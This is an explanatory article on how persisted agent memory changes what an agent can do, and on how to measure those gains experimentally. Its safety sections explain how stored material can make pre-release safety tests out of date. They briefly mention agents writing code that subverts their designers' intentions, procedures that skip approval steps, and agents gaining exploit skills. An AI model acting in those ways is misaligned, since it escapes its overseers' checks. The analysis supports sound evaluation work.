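# Which kinds of persisted agent state carry capability

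## What an agent keeps between sessions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. The model consists of numerical weights, which its developer sets in training and which normally stay the same once the model is in use. Such a model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless". A model works from its weights and its context window, the text it can read at one time.

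The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model its tools, runs the actions the model requests and assembles the text for the context window. It can also write a file and read it back a month later, so the agent can keep material that the model alone would lose. A session lasts as long as one context window. Persisted state is anything an agent system stores in one session and can use in a later one, apart from the model's original weights. The store is the set of files, or the database, that holds this state.

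According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context window and carries knowledge over in two ways. Users write instructions and project facts in files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads both at the start of every conversation.

### Five kinds of persisted state

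The example throughout is a hypothetical agent that prepares a company's monthly sales report. It queries the order database, adds up sales by region, checks the totals against the accounting ledger and writes a document for the finance director. After six months, its store holds five items, one of each kind of persisted state.

- A user preference is a stored statement of how a particular person wants things done or presented. The finance director wants the regional table on the first page, with amounts in thousands.
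- A factual note is a stored statement about the world, the working environment or the user. The agent has noted that the database keeps refunds in a separate table from orders.
- An episodic log is a record of what happened in a past session, raw or in summary. The agent has the log of its March run, which failed because the sales total did not match the ledger.
- Reusable code is a stored program or function that the agent can run again. A reconciliation script compares the database with the ledger day by day and prints the days that disagree.
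- A learned procedure is a set of stored instructions, in words, for a class of tasks. The agent has one for tracing mismatched totals: narrow the gap to a single day, then look for missing refunds, then for duplicate orders, then for orders that the two systems date differently.

Several kinds of state can be stored together. A skill package, for example, is a folder that holds a learned procedure and, optionally, reusable code and reference files. Agent Skills' *what are skills*, which documents the format, lists a required instructions file and optional folders for scripts, documentation and templates. One such folder could hold the tracing procedure, the reconciliation script and the note about refunds.

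### How stored material changes behaviour

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the process as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a user message. The operation $R$ selects material from the store $M_t$. The model, with weights $\theta$, combines the input, the selected material and its current goals $g_t$ to produce an action $a_t$. The operation $U$ then updates the store using the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any signal of success $r_t$. Even when the weights stay fixed, the same input can lead to a different action at a later step because $M_t$ has changed. In practice, the harness writes material to the store, later selects some of it, and puts it to use.

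*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides writing to memory into formation, which extracts what may be useful later, and evolution, which merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use. According to Du, some harnesses follow fixed rules for these steps, such as deleting records after a set number of days, while others let the model call storage operations as tools and a few train the model to manage its store. The sales agent's harness might save the March log automatically, but the note about refunds exists only because the model wrote it.

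An agent has to select what it loads because the context window is limited and long contexts cause problems of their own. Anthropic advises users to keep each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, since longer files take up context and the model follows them less reliably. Skill packages load in stages. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* puts the name and description of each skill at about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and these are always in the context window. The instructions, under 5,000 tokens, load when a task calls for them, and the accompanying files load only as needed. According to Anthropic, the model itself selects relevant skills from their descriptions. Other harnesses search the store for entries that resemble the current input. Du points out that the input is often a poor search query. A user who asks why "that" crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago,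 which may share hardly a word with the question. Similarly, a request for "the usual report" might bring up the director's layout preference but miss the tracing procedure, in which case the agent would perform as if the procedure had never been stored.

The selected material can affect what the agent does in two ways. Text, such as a preference, a factual note, a log or a learned procedure, goes into the context window, where the model has to interpret it and may not follow it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the contents of memory files as context and "not enforced configuration", and warns that if two instructions conflict the model may pick one arbitrarily. If the material is code, the harness can run it instead. In Anthropic's skill packages, a bundled script can run without its contents entering the context window. The sales agent's model needs only the list of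 days that the reconciliation script prints. Running a stored program also means the model doesn't have to write it again, which, as Du notes, avoids the errors that rewriting would introduce.

An agent's actions determine what it writes to its store, and what it has written shapes its later actions. Du warns that one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps. If the sales agent had wrongly recorded in March that the ledger leaves out refunds, every later report could repeat the mistake.

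### Levels of continual learning

Researchers discuss such systems under the heading of continual learning, meaning that a system goes on adapting to experience after its release. In 2026 Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, set out three levels of it, with the frozen system as the baseline:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
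|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No adaptation |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store; the weights stay fixed | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters of the system | Across sessions |

They express the difference through an internal state $z_{s,t}$, the system's condition after turn $t$ of session $s$. The system draws its output for an input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t}$ equals $z_{0,0}$ for every session and turn, so the output depends only on the input. Suppose the finance director corrects the layout in March. An in-context system would keep to the new layout for the rest of that session and lose it afterwards. A storage-based system could still apply the correction in April, and so could a parameter-based system, whose weights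 the correction would have changed. A real agent can combine all three levels, and its operator can keep a separate store for each user or pool many users' experience in one.

This section covers the storage-based level, whose upper boundary is somewhat unclear. Pacchiardi and colleagues place skill packages and agents that repeatedly edit their own context at this level, but they count changes to the agent's architecture as parameter-based because their definition of a parameter includes how the models in a system are connected. Under this definition, an agent that adds a script to a folder is making a storage-based change, while one that rewires its own harness is making a parameter-based change. Sumers and colleagues treat both as updates to the agent's code. Some writers reserve the term continual learning for changes to the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When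 AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) does so and treats memory separately for a practical reason, which is that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

### Semantic, episodic and procedural memory

Much of the literature sorts agent memory into categories from psychology. Endel Tulving first distinguished episodic memory, which is memory of events a person took part in, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A third category, procedural memory, is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) gives these definitions and adds that semantic memory can include facts about oneself.

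Sumers and colleagues applied the three categories to language agents in their CoALA framework. Episodic memory holds the agent's earlier experience, semantic memory holds its knowledge about the world and itself, and procedural memory holds the model's weights and the agent's code. Hu and colleagues instead sort memory by purpose. Factual memory keeps the agent consistent with what it has learned about users and the environment. Experiential memory improves its performance on tasks, and is divided into cases (records of past attempts), strategies (lessons and workflows in words) and skills (executable code). The five kinds of persisted state fit into the two schemes roughly as follows.

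| Kind | Item in the sales agent's store | CoALA | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | Layout of the report | Semantic | Factual, about the user |
| Factual note | Refunds in a separate table | Semantic | Factual, about the environment |
| Episodic log | Failed run in March | Episodic | Experiential (case); a dialogue history is factual |
| Reusable code | Reconciliation script | Procedural | Experiential (skill) |
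| Learned procedure | Tracing mismatched totals | Procedural or semantic | Experiential (strategy) |

Reusable code is the easiest to classify. Sumers and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Du all treat the program library of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as procedural or as a set of skills. None of these schemes has a separate category for user preferences. Du puts "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" under semantic memory, and Hu and colleagues list preferences among the facts about a user, with identity and past commitments. A limit on "semantic" or "factual" memory would therefore restrict both the director's layout and the note about the refunds table, although only the note helps the agent get the totals right.

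The two schemes classify logs differently. CoALA has one category for past experience. Hu and colleagues split it across their main division, putting conversation history under factual memory and records of task attempts under experiential memory. In their scheme, a transcript of the director's remarks is factual memory and the log of the March run is experiential memory.

Lessons written in words cause the most confusion. Reflexion, a system from 2023, has a model write a critique of its failed attempt and read the critique before it tries again. Sumers and colleagues, who proposed the CoALA framework, treat the stored critiques as semantic memory, Du lists the system as "reflective episodic", and Hu and colleagues place it among the strategies. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) applies CoALA but arrives at episodic memory instead. A related proposal, *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026),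 counts some stores of experience as procedural. The classifications differ because a critique comes from an event, may state a fact and may give advice. The example that Sumers and colleagues quote from Reflexion, that there is no dishwasher in the kitchen, is a factual note. "Search the whole kitchen before leaving it" would be a learned procedure. The five kinds are therefore meant for sorting single items by their content, which avoids having to decide where a whole system belongs.

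Even so, material moves from one kind to another. In Du's example, an agent condenses records of a user correcting the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February into one preference. The sales agent's procedure may have come from the March log in a similar way. Human memory is no more cleanly divided, since research on consolidation suggests that its systems interact and gradually transform one another's contents, as *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* points out.

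The categories also don't specify how long each kind of memory should last. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA for not giving semantic and episodic memory different rules for update and decay. It argues that a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting pattern of behaviour. In the CoALA paper, Sumers and colleagues do consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing to the other two, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

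### Capability, propensity, knowledge and affordance

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing what a stored item does to an agent, which the item's type alone does not determine. Capabilities are what a system can do, from general abilities such as planning many steps ahead to specific ones such as assisting with chemical synthesis. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses requests or how honest it is. Together these form what they call the behavioural profile. They exclude factual knowledge, meaning single pieces of information such as a customer's billing record, and affordances, which are the tools, permissions and connections that make an action possible. They exclude these because a fact or a permission matters in particular situations and does not amount to a general trait.

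In the sales example, the layout preference affects propensity, since the agent could always have put the regional table on the first page and now does so by default. The tracing procedure is the most likely to add capability, because it could help with mismatches the agent has never seen. The note about refunds is factual knowledge that is decisive for this database but useless for another company's. The reconciliation script lets the agent do a check it might otherwise get wrong, but only while it has the affordance of permission to query the database.

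The kind of state an agent stores only loosely predicts its effect. A learned procedure that skips an approval step changes the agent's propensity. A preference for "totals net of refunds, as in the ledger" includes the fact that the ledger's totals are net of refunds. Factual knowledge can also matter more to safety than its place outside the profile suggests. A stored password may let an agent enter a protected system it otherwise could not, but a test of general hacking skill would give the agent the same score with or without the password.

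### Why tests of a fresh model can expire

An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do a particular harmful thing. The evidence usually comes from tests before release, and Pacchiardi and colleagues object that these tests describe the deployed system only if it does not change afterwards. Suppose evaluators tested the sales agent in January with an empty store, and it could not reconcile the accounts. By June the same weights, now with the script, the procedure and the note about refunds, might manage it, and the January result would no longer describe the agent in use. This task is harmless, but the same reasoning applies to harmful ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that assists a security researcher and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect of legitimate work. Agents with different users also accumulate different stores,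 so evaluators have no single later version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative limits its own warning to systems whose weights change. An operator can indeed delete a stored item, but the old test remains inaccurate until then, and someone has to know which item to delete. The inability argument may still hold if the store adds too little to matter, or if evaluators test the agent with a realistic store in place. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves call harmful shifts at the storage-based level plausible, and they reason mainly from failures in long sessions and after fine-tuning (further training of the weights). Whether a particular inability argument fails therefore depends on how much the stored material helps with the task. Researchers have begun to measure this with tests such as *Continual Learning Bench*, which checks whether agents improve with experience in six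 fields, including database querying.

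## Measuring what each kind of state adds

Measuring how much a stored item adds requires a paired test, in which the same model attempts the same tasks in the same harness, once with the item and once without it. The tools, permissions, number of attempts and budget should also match, so that any difference in success comes from the item or from chance. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for such research, describes this as a matched comparison of a stateful agent with a reset one. It criticizes many existing benchmarks for testing only whether an agent can recall a fixed history, since good recall does not guarantee better actions later.

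In the sales example, the agent would attempt June's reconciliation once with its six months of notes and once with an empty store. To measure a single item, such as the tracing procedure, the experimenter can add it to an empty store or, in an ablation, remove it from the full one. The two methods can give different results, because other items in the store may duplicate the procedure or be useless without it. SkillsBench, a benchmark for skill packages, also compares agents with and without the stored material. The same design can measure a propensity if the experimenter counts refusals instead of solved tasks.

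### Normalized gain

A raw difference in success rates ignores how much room the agent had to improve. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% halves its failures, while one that goes from 10% to 15% still fails almost as often as before, yet both gain five percentage points. The normalized gain corrects for this by dividing the improvement by the share of tasks that the agent failed without the state:

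$$g = \frac{v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}}{1 - v_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $v$ is the success rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a configuration, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, solves 43.0% of its tasks without the state and 61.2% with it. It gains 18.2 percentage points out of a possible 57.0, so $g = 0.182 / 0.570 = 0.319$, or 31.9%. On net, the state turned just under a third of the failures into successes. The agent may also have failed some tasks with the state that it solved without it, but $g$ does not count these separately.

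Normalized gain becomes unstable when the success rate without the state is already high. An agent that goes from 95% to 96% has a normalized gain of 20%, and one that falls from 90% to 80% has a normalized gain of −100%. The raw success rates therefore need to appear next to the normalized gain. For an inability argument, the success rate with the state matters more than either kind of gain. If an agent goes from 0% to 5% on a dangerous task, its normalized gain is only 5%, but nobody can still argue that it is unable to do the task.

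### Two kinds of state at once

A paired test of one kind of state can't show how that kind combines with another. A two-by-two design covers the four combinations of two kinds, A and B: neither, A alone, B alone and both. The interaction term is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

The same quantity can be written as

$$I = [v(\text{both}) - v(B)] - [v(A) - v(\text{neither})]$$

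which is what A adds when B is already there, minus what A adds on its own. If $I$ is zero, the two contributions simply add up. If it is positive, each kind is worth more in the presence of the other. The sales agent's reconciliation script would be a case of this if the agent could only run it after reading in a note where the database keeps refunds. A negative value means that the two kinds overlap. The note about refunds and the log of the March run may both contain the fact that refunds have their own table, and then either would do.

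The interaction term also explains why adding an item and removing it give different results. Removing A from the full store measures $v(\text{both}) - v(B)$, whereas adding A to an empty store measures $v(A) - v(\text{neither})$. When two items overlap heavily, an experimenter could remove each one separately, see no loss either time, and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Facts and procedures in a traffic simulator

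*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent under all four conditions in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent first explored the simulator for about 80 hours, with Claude Opus 5 as its main model. It set itself tasks, attempted them, had a separate critic agent check the results and wrote down what it had learned. It started with 5 procedures and 10 factual pages and finished with 150 procedures and 153 pages. One page explains how SUMO computes an equilibrium in which no driver can find a faster route, and one procedure covers giving emergency vehicles priority at traffic lights.

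The researchers then froze the store and gave it to other models, which attempted 40 tasks set aside for testing. In one, the agent has to time three traffic lights so that cars on a main road get consecutive green lights. In another, it has to test whether a new link between two roads makes the average journey slower. Every task began in a fresh session, and the agent could not add what it learned during the test to its procedures or pages. The fifth condition was Claude Code without the SimSkill harness.

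| Condition | Qwen3.7-Max, tasks solved of 40 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tasks solved of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 13 | 34 |
| SimSkill harness, no memory | 16 | 34 |
| Harness and factual pages | 19 | 35 |
| Harness and procedures | 20 | 37 |
| Harness and both | 23 | 38 |

Measured in tasks solved, the interaction between procedures and pages is 23 − 20 − 19 + 16 = 0 for Qwen3.7-Max and 38 − 37 − 35 + 34 = 0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The procedures added four tasks for Qwen3.7-Max with or without the pages, and the pages added three with or without the procedures. In total, memory added seven tasks for Qwen3.7-Max and four for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The normalized gain, which divides the added tasks by the number failed with the harness alone, is larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (4/6, or 67%) than for Qwen3.7-Max (7/24, or 29%).

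The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Liu, Wang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 25 percentage points as their main result, based on the complete system with Qwen3.7-Max solving ten more tasks than plain Claude Code. Three of those ten came from the harness, which has a critic agent check each result and allows up to three attempts. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the harness alone gave no improvement.

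These conditions differ by very few tasks. Procedures beat factual pages by one task for Qwen3.7-Max and by two for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A sign test, which counts only the tasks whose outcome changed, helps estimate how easily chance could produce such differences. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's four extra successes came with no losses on other tasks, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in eight. For Qwen3.7-Max's seven extra successes, the figure is one in 64 under the same assumption. The totals cannot confirm that there were no losses.

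The interaction is even less certain because it combines the errors of four counts. If the counts for Qwen3.7-Max were independent, the interaction's standard error would be about six tasks, though it is probably smaller because all the conditions share the same 40 tasks. A value of exactly zero in both models is therefore partly luck, and it is hard to distinguish from a slight overlap. If pages and procedures had each independently fixed failures at the rate it did alone, Qwen3.7-Max would have solved 22.5 tasks on average with both, half a task fewer than it did.

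Claude Opus 5 judged which attempts succeeded. In a separate session, it received the task and the saved record of each attempt, reran the simulations and checked the numerical claims. This is a more demanding check than reading the agent's report, but the same model had written most of the memory, so it might favour solutions that follow its own methods. The records also list which stored items the agent used, which could reveal the memory condition to the judge. On a second, harder set of 40 tasks, another model, GLM-5.2, also scored partial completion. It gave the complete SimSkill system a higher mean score than plain Claude Code, both when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.940 against 0.891) and when it ran on Qwen3.7-Max (0.728 against 0.674). These scores support the overall benefit of SimSkill but do not help rank the kinds of memory, because GLM-5.2 did not score the separate memory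 conditions.

The label "procedural" covers two of the five kinds of persisted state. Each SimSkill procedure is a skill package with written instructions and, in many cases, executable scripts. The four tasks that procedures added for Qwen3.7-Max could have come from the instructions, the scripts or both together. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed another condition in which the agent kept the instructions but lost the scripts. The amount of retrieved material is less of a problem because the harness retrieves at most ten items in total, whether the agent has one kind of memory or both, though the items may have differed in length.

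A store can change the cost and speed of a task as well as its success. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median cost of a task was $1.41 with procedures alone and $1.31 with pages alone, but $0.78 with both. The two kinds therefore seem to have reinforced each other in saving effort, although their effects on success were only additive. Qwen3.7-Max, however, was slower and more expensive with both than with either alone. Plain Claude Code was cheaper still, at $0.49 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $1.03 for Qwen3.7-Max, and often solved the easiest tasks on a smaller budget. A paired test with a tight spending limit could therefore find a smaller benefit from memory, or none.

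GLM-5.2 gained nothing from using the store. With the complete system, it solved one task fewer than plain Claude Code on the first set and the same number on the harder set. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four points at which stored material can fail: the system may not preserve it, the agent may not get access to it, the agent may not use it, or using it may not change the outcome. All three models had the same store, so preservation cannot explain the difference in their results, but the success rate alone does not show which of the other three was responsible.

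### Other tasks, other rankings

In conversation, the ranking looks quite different. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng et al., 2026) tested a system that keeps three layers of memory about a user's past conversations. The lowest layer holds the raw exchanges, each with a numerical representation that lets the system search by similarity of meaning. When several similar exchanges have accumulated, a model summarizes the episode, then extracts separate facts from the summary and the original exchanges. With GPT-4.1-mini, the complete system scored 81.10% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about what speakers said in ten multi-session conversations. The score fell to 79.94% without the summaries, 70.58% without the facts, and 51.88% without the raw exchanges.

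Raw logs did so well partly because LoCoMo tests recall, and the answers are in the conversations. GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.18% with the whole conversation in its context window, better than any of the memory systems in the comparison. Here the store gives the model access to information, and there is little sign that it teaches the model to do anything. RecMem's design also favours the logs. An exchange on a topic that never recurs stays in the lowest layer, so turning that layer off removes it entirely. Dai and colleagues also kept the retrieval budget of the remaining layers fixed, so each ablation reduced the amount of text in the context window as well as removing one kind of memory.

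The summaries add only 1.16 points as something to read when answering a question, but they also help the model extract facts. When the model extracted facts directly from the conversations, without summaries, the score dropped from 79.94% to 74.22%. The summaries had helped the model notice which details they left out, and it then stored those details as facts. An ablation that hides stored items at retrieval doesn't measure this contribution, because the facts already exist by then. Removing the facts lowers the score by 10.52 points, but RecMem's facts include user preferences, so this loss does not separate what the agent knows about the world from what it knows about the user's wishes.

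The kinds of memory ranked differently again in mobile testing. In *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied AdaptiTest, an agent that tests Android apps by operating their screens. Its episodic memory holds the routes and outcomes of earlier tests, its semantic memory holds facts about each app's pages and controls, and its procedural memory holds strategies, such as how to recover from a wrong turn. In the ablation, they hid one layer at a time from retrieval while the agent kept writing to all three. The agent completed 12 of 12 runs with all layers available, 6 of 12 with episodic memory hidden, and none with either semantic or procedural memory hidden.

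The three ablations each removed only one kind of memory, so they can be compared by how many percentage points the agent lost.

| Memory removed | Traffic simulation, Qwen3.7-Max | Traffic simulation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Recalling conversations | Mobile testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Not tested | Not tested | 29.2 | 50, routes and outcomes |
| Summaries of episodes | Not tested | Not tested | 1.2 | Not tested separately |
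| Facts | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 100 |
| Procedures | 10.0 | 7.5 | None in the system | 100 |

The large losses in mobile testing come from the way the tasks are built. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, every task requires the agent to use its facts at least once to confirm that it has reached the right screen, and to use its strategies to recover from a failed step. If either kind of memory is missing, the agent cannot finish. This contrasts sharply with the simple addition in SimSkill. With episodic memory always present, $v(\text{both})$ is 1 for facts and strategies, while $v$ is 0 for either alone. The researchers did not test an agent with episodic memory but neither facts nor strategies. However, an agent with no memory of any kind failed all 12 runs. If one with only episodic memory did the same, the interaction would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, meaning the whole benefit came from having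 facts and strategies together.

This experiment's perfect score against zero is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the 12 runs cover only four tasks, with three runs each. The paper gives a probability of about 0.0005 for the difference between 12 and 0, but this assumes that the runs are independent, and the authors warn that they are not. With four independent tasks, even the most extreme possible result would have a probability of 0.125. The authors also acknowledge that the software they examined differs in some respects from their description of the memory system.

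A more serious problem is that a comparison agent with no memory, which looked at the live screen and decided where to tap, also completed 12 of 12 runs. It took 6.0 screenshots per run, against 3.5 for AdaptiTest, and used a vision tool to locate items on the screen 2.5 times per run, which AdaptiTest never did. So the stored facts and strategies made up for a limitation of AdaptiTest's harness, and the drop to zero measures how much that harness depends on them.

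### Extra text and helpful content

Stored material also makes the prompt longer. The extra text could help for reasons that have little to do with its content, for instance if a file of notes leads the model to work more systematically. It could also hurt performance by distracting the model. An experimenter needs a control condition in which the agent gets material of the same size and form but with the wrong information, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of adding text.

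Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, ran this kind of control on a small model they had trained to keep notes in files. The model worked on four types of task: shopping, repairing software, researching questions and developing machine-learning models. The tasks were long enough that the harness often had to clear the context window before the agent finished, and the agent could then resume from its notes. The first time the context was cleared in each run, the experimenters made three copies of the run. One kept the notes intact, one had blank files, and the "shuffled" copy had notes of similar length from a different task of the same type. The model, task state, tools and remaining budget were identical in all three.

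Blank notes reduced average success by 14.1 percentage points relative to intact notes, and shuffled notes reduced it by 11.5 points. Shuffled notes were only 2.6 points better than blank ones, which suggests that most of the benefit came from information about the task at hand rather than from having some text in the files. The split is approximate, because notes from another task can contain useful general advice and can also mislead the agent. Both interventions lowered success in all four types of task. The largest loss from blanking was 29.4 points in shopping, where later purchases depend on earlier ones, and the largest from shuffling was 16.7 points in research.

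These were working notes for a task in progress, and an agent that loses its place halfway through a job will do worse. The agent began each new task with no memory, so the experiment does not measure what it could learn from one task and apply to another. An experimenter could, however, use the same method on the sales agent by replacing its tracing procedure with an equally long procedure for formatting charts. If the agent still reconciled the accounts more often than it did with a blank file, some of the tracing procedure's apparent benefit would come from something other than tracing.

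Luo and colleagues also found that the effect of removing state depends on whether the agent has had a chance to adjust. Their trained model could use a short continuation file, which summarized the state of its work, and any other files it chose to create. With access to all of these files, it succeeded in 97.1% of shopping sessions. When the researchers restricted it to the continuation file, its success in shopping fell to zero because it kept trying to write to files it was no longer allowed to use. They trained another copy of the model under the restriction from the start, and it learned to put everything into the one file. That copy averaged 41.8% over the four types of task, against 54.4% for the model with full access. Suddenly removing state can therefore make it look more necessary than it would be to an agent that had adapted to working without it.

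### Separating the store from the harness

A harness is easily confused with the state it keeps, as two scores for one model illustrate. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores from the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the context window. The normalized gain is 99.7%, or 37.2 of the 37.3 percentage points left above the Standard score.

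This comparison changes the harness and the retained material together, so it can't measure the effect of either one. It also doesn't show whether persisted state helps. Managing the context window largely means deciding what a model keeps in view and what it drops, and an agent can do that within a single session and store nothing for the next one. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the retained material, an experimenter could run the Provider Adapter harness with that material intact, blank and shuffled, as Luo and colleagues did with their notes. SimSkill's no-memory condition serves a similar purpose. Without it, the three tasks that Qwen3.7-Max gained from the harness would have counted as an effect of memory.

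The gap between the two scores matters to safety evaluators whatever its cause, because the same model did far better in one harness than in the other. Evaluators who base an inability argument on tests in a single harness have to justify the assumption that no one will use the model in a better one. They also have to check the separate assumption about an empty store.

### Replay, near variants and new tasks

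How much a store adds also depends on how closely the test resembles the experience from which the stored material came. There are three degrees of transfer:

- Replay means doing the same task again. The sales agent reruns the March report with the March data.
- A near variant keeps the same kind of task but changes the details. In April the ledger and the database disagree on a different day, and for a different reason.
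- A new task requires the agent to combine or generalize what it has stored. The agent might use what it knows about tracing sales totals to find an error in the payroll.

An agent can succeed at replay by copying an answer, so a high score there shows little about general ability. The score may still matter for safety, because replay can let an agent perform a harmful act that it couldn't perform before. Replay is also fragile. In one case that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected, AdaptiTest had stored the position of a button in the WPS Office app. After an update from version 14.43 to 14.45, a tap in the same place selected a different category of template. More general knowledge, such as the fact that the app has a template page, may still hold after such a change.

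Their experiments on near variants show how a test's design can produce its result. In one comparison, AdaptiTest had to find the right entry among similar ones, such as the button for train tickets next to the one for hotels. With memory it reached the target in 24 of 24 runs and averaged 3.0 actions. Without memory it succeeded in 21 of 24 and averaged 6.0. But the researchers had instructed the agent without memory to try a neighbouring entry first, so its wrong turns were scripted. In another comparison, memory reduced the average from 28.8 actions per run to 24.8, but the version without memory had to perform four extra exploratory steps. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out both problems and conclude that neither result is an unbiased measure of how much time memory saves.

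SimSkill comes closest to a test on new tasks. In one of the harder tasks, the agent had to estimate how a new bypass would change traffic and the distribution of homes and jobs in a small town over ten years. It retrieved eight procedures and two factual pages, on subjects such as building a road grid and comparing costs with benefits. None of them solved the whole problem, so the agent had to combine them into its own workflow. On the harder set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from solving 9 to 11 of 20 tasks in the third of four difficulty tiers, and from 10 to 16 of 20 in the fourth, which Liu, Wang and colleagues designed to demand the most generalization.

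These figures compare the complete system with plain Claude Code, so they include any effect of the harness. The harness alone had not helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the easier set, so memory is the more likely cause, but the researchers did not repeat the ablation on the harder set. The tiers are also an imperfect guide to difficulty, as the model solved more tasks in the fourth than in the third. The test tasks were new, but the agent had already covered most of their subjects, including road network design, traffic signals and public transport, during its 80 hours of exploration. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same store would help an agent with a different simulator, and they list this as a question for future work.

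## Learned procedures

In the SimSkill experiment, learned procedures helped slightly more than factual pages did. Several larger experiments have measured the effect of learned procedures on other kinds of work. Most of them use skill packages, so they also test any scripts and reference files that come with the written instructions.

Suppose the finance director writes in July that the sales total looks wrong. The sales agent's model reads the short description of the tracing procedure, judges that the procedure fits the request, loads the full text and follows the steps. The text can also include checks, such as adding up the corrected total again, and warnings, such as that the ledger closes a day later than the database. Without the procedure, the agent might discover all of this by trial and error, but it might also run out of time or stop at a plausible wrong answer.

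*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) includes a task in which the agent has to find which river stations are at risk of flooding, using flow records from the US Geological Survey. Without a package, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded in 1.9% of runs. They could fit a distribution but didn't know which one hydrologists use. The package names the one the agency uses for flood frequency, the log-Pearson type III, and explains which functions to call and how to interpret the parameters. With it, agents succeeded in 68.5% of runs.

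Examples like this suggest why procedures should help most where a model has little training data. Training data includes a lot of ordinary programming and mathematics, so a written procedure for these mostly repeats what the model's weights already contain. Specialist conventions appear less often, and a model cannot easily work them out from general principles.

### Packages written by people

Li and colleagues selected 87 tasks in eight fields from 400 candidates for their benchmark. Each task runs in an isolated environment, and a fixed program checks the result. People wrote the packages for whole classes of tasks, and reviewers rejected any that contained the answer to a particular task. The instructions never mention the packages, so the agent has to notice them and decide to use them. The researchers tested 18 configurations of model and harness and ran every task three times with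 packages and three times without.

On average, packages raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, but by very different amounts. The table shows nine of the configurations, ordered by gain. OpenHands is an open-source harness, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI come from the developers of the models they run.

| Harness and model | Without packages | With packages | Gain, points | Normalized gain |
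|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
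| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 | 12.1% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

The harness affects how much a model benefits from the same packages. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a package in 90.4% of its runs in Gemini CLI but in only 54.0% in OpenHands. In OpenHands, it succeeded in 68.7% of the runs in which it opened one and, judging by the published counts, in about 34% of the others, almost the same as its pass rate without packages. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of opening a package, because the model may have opened packages more often on tasks where they were useful. Li and colleagues conclude that finding packages is usually not the main obstacle. For instance, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness opened one in 99.2% of runs and still failed a third of the time.

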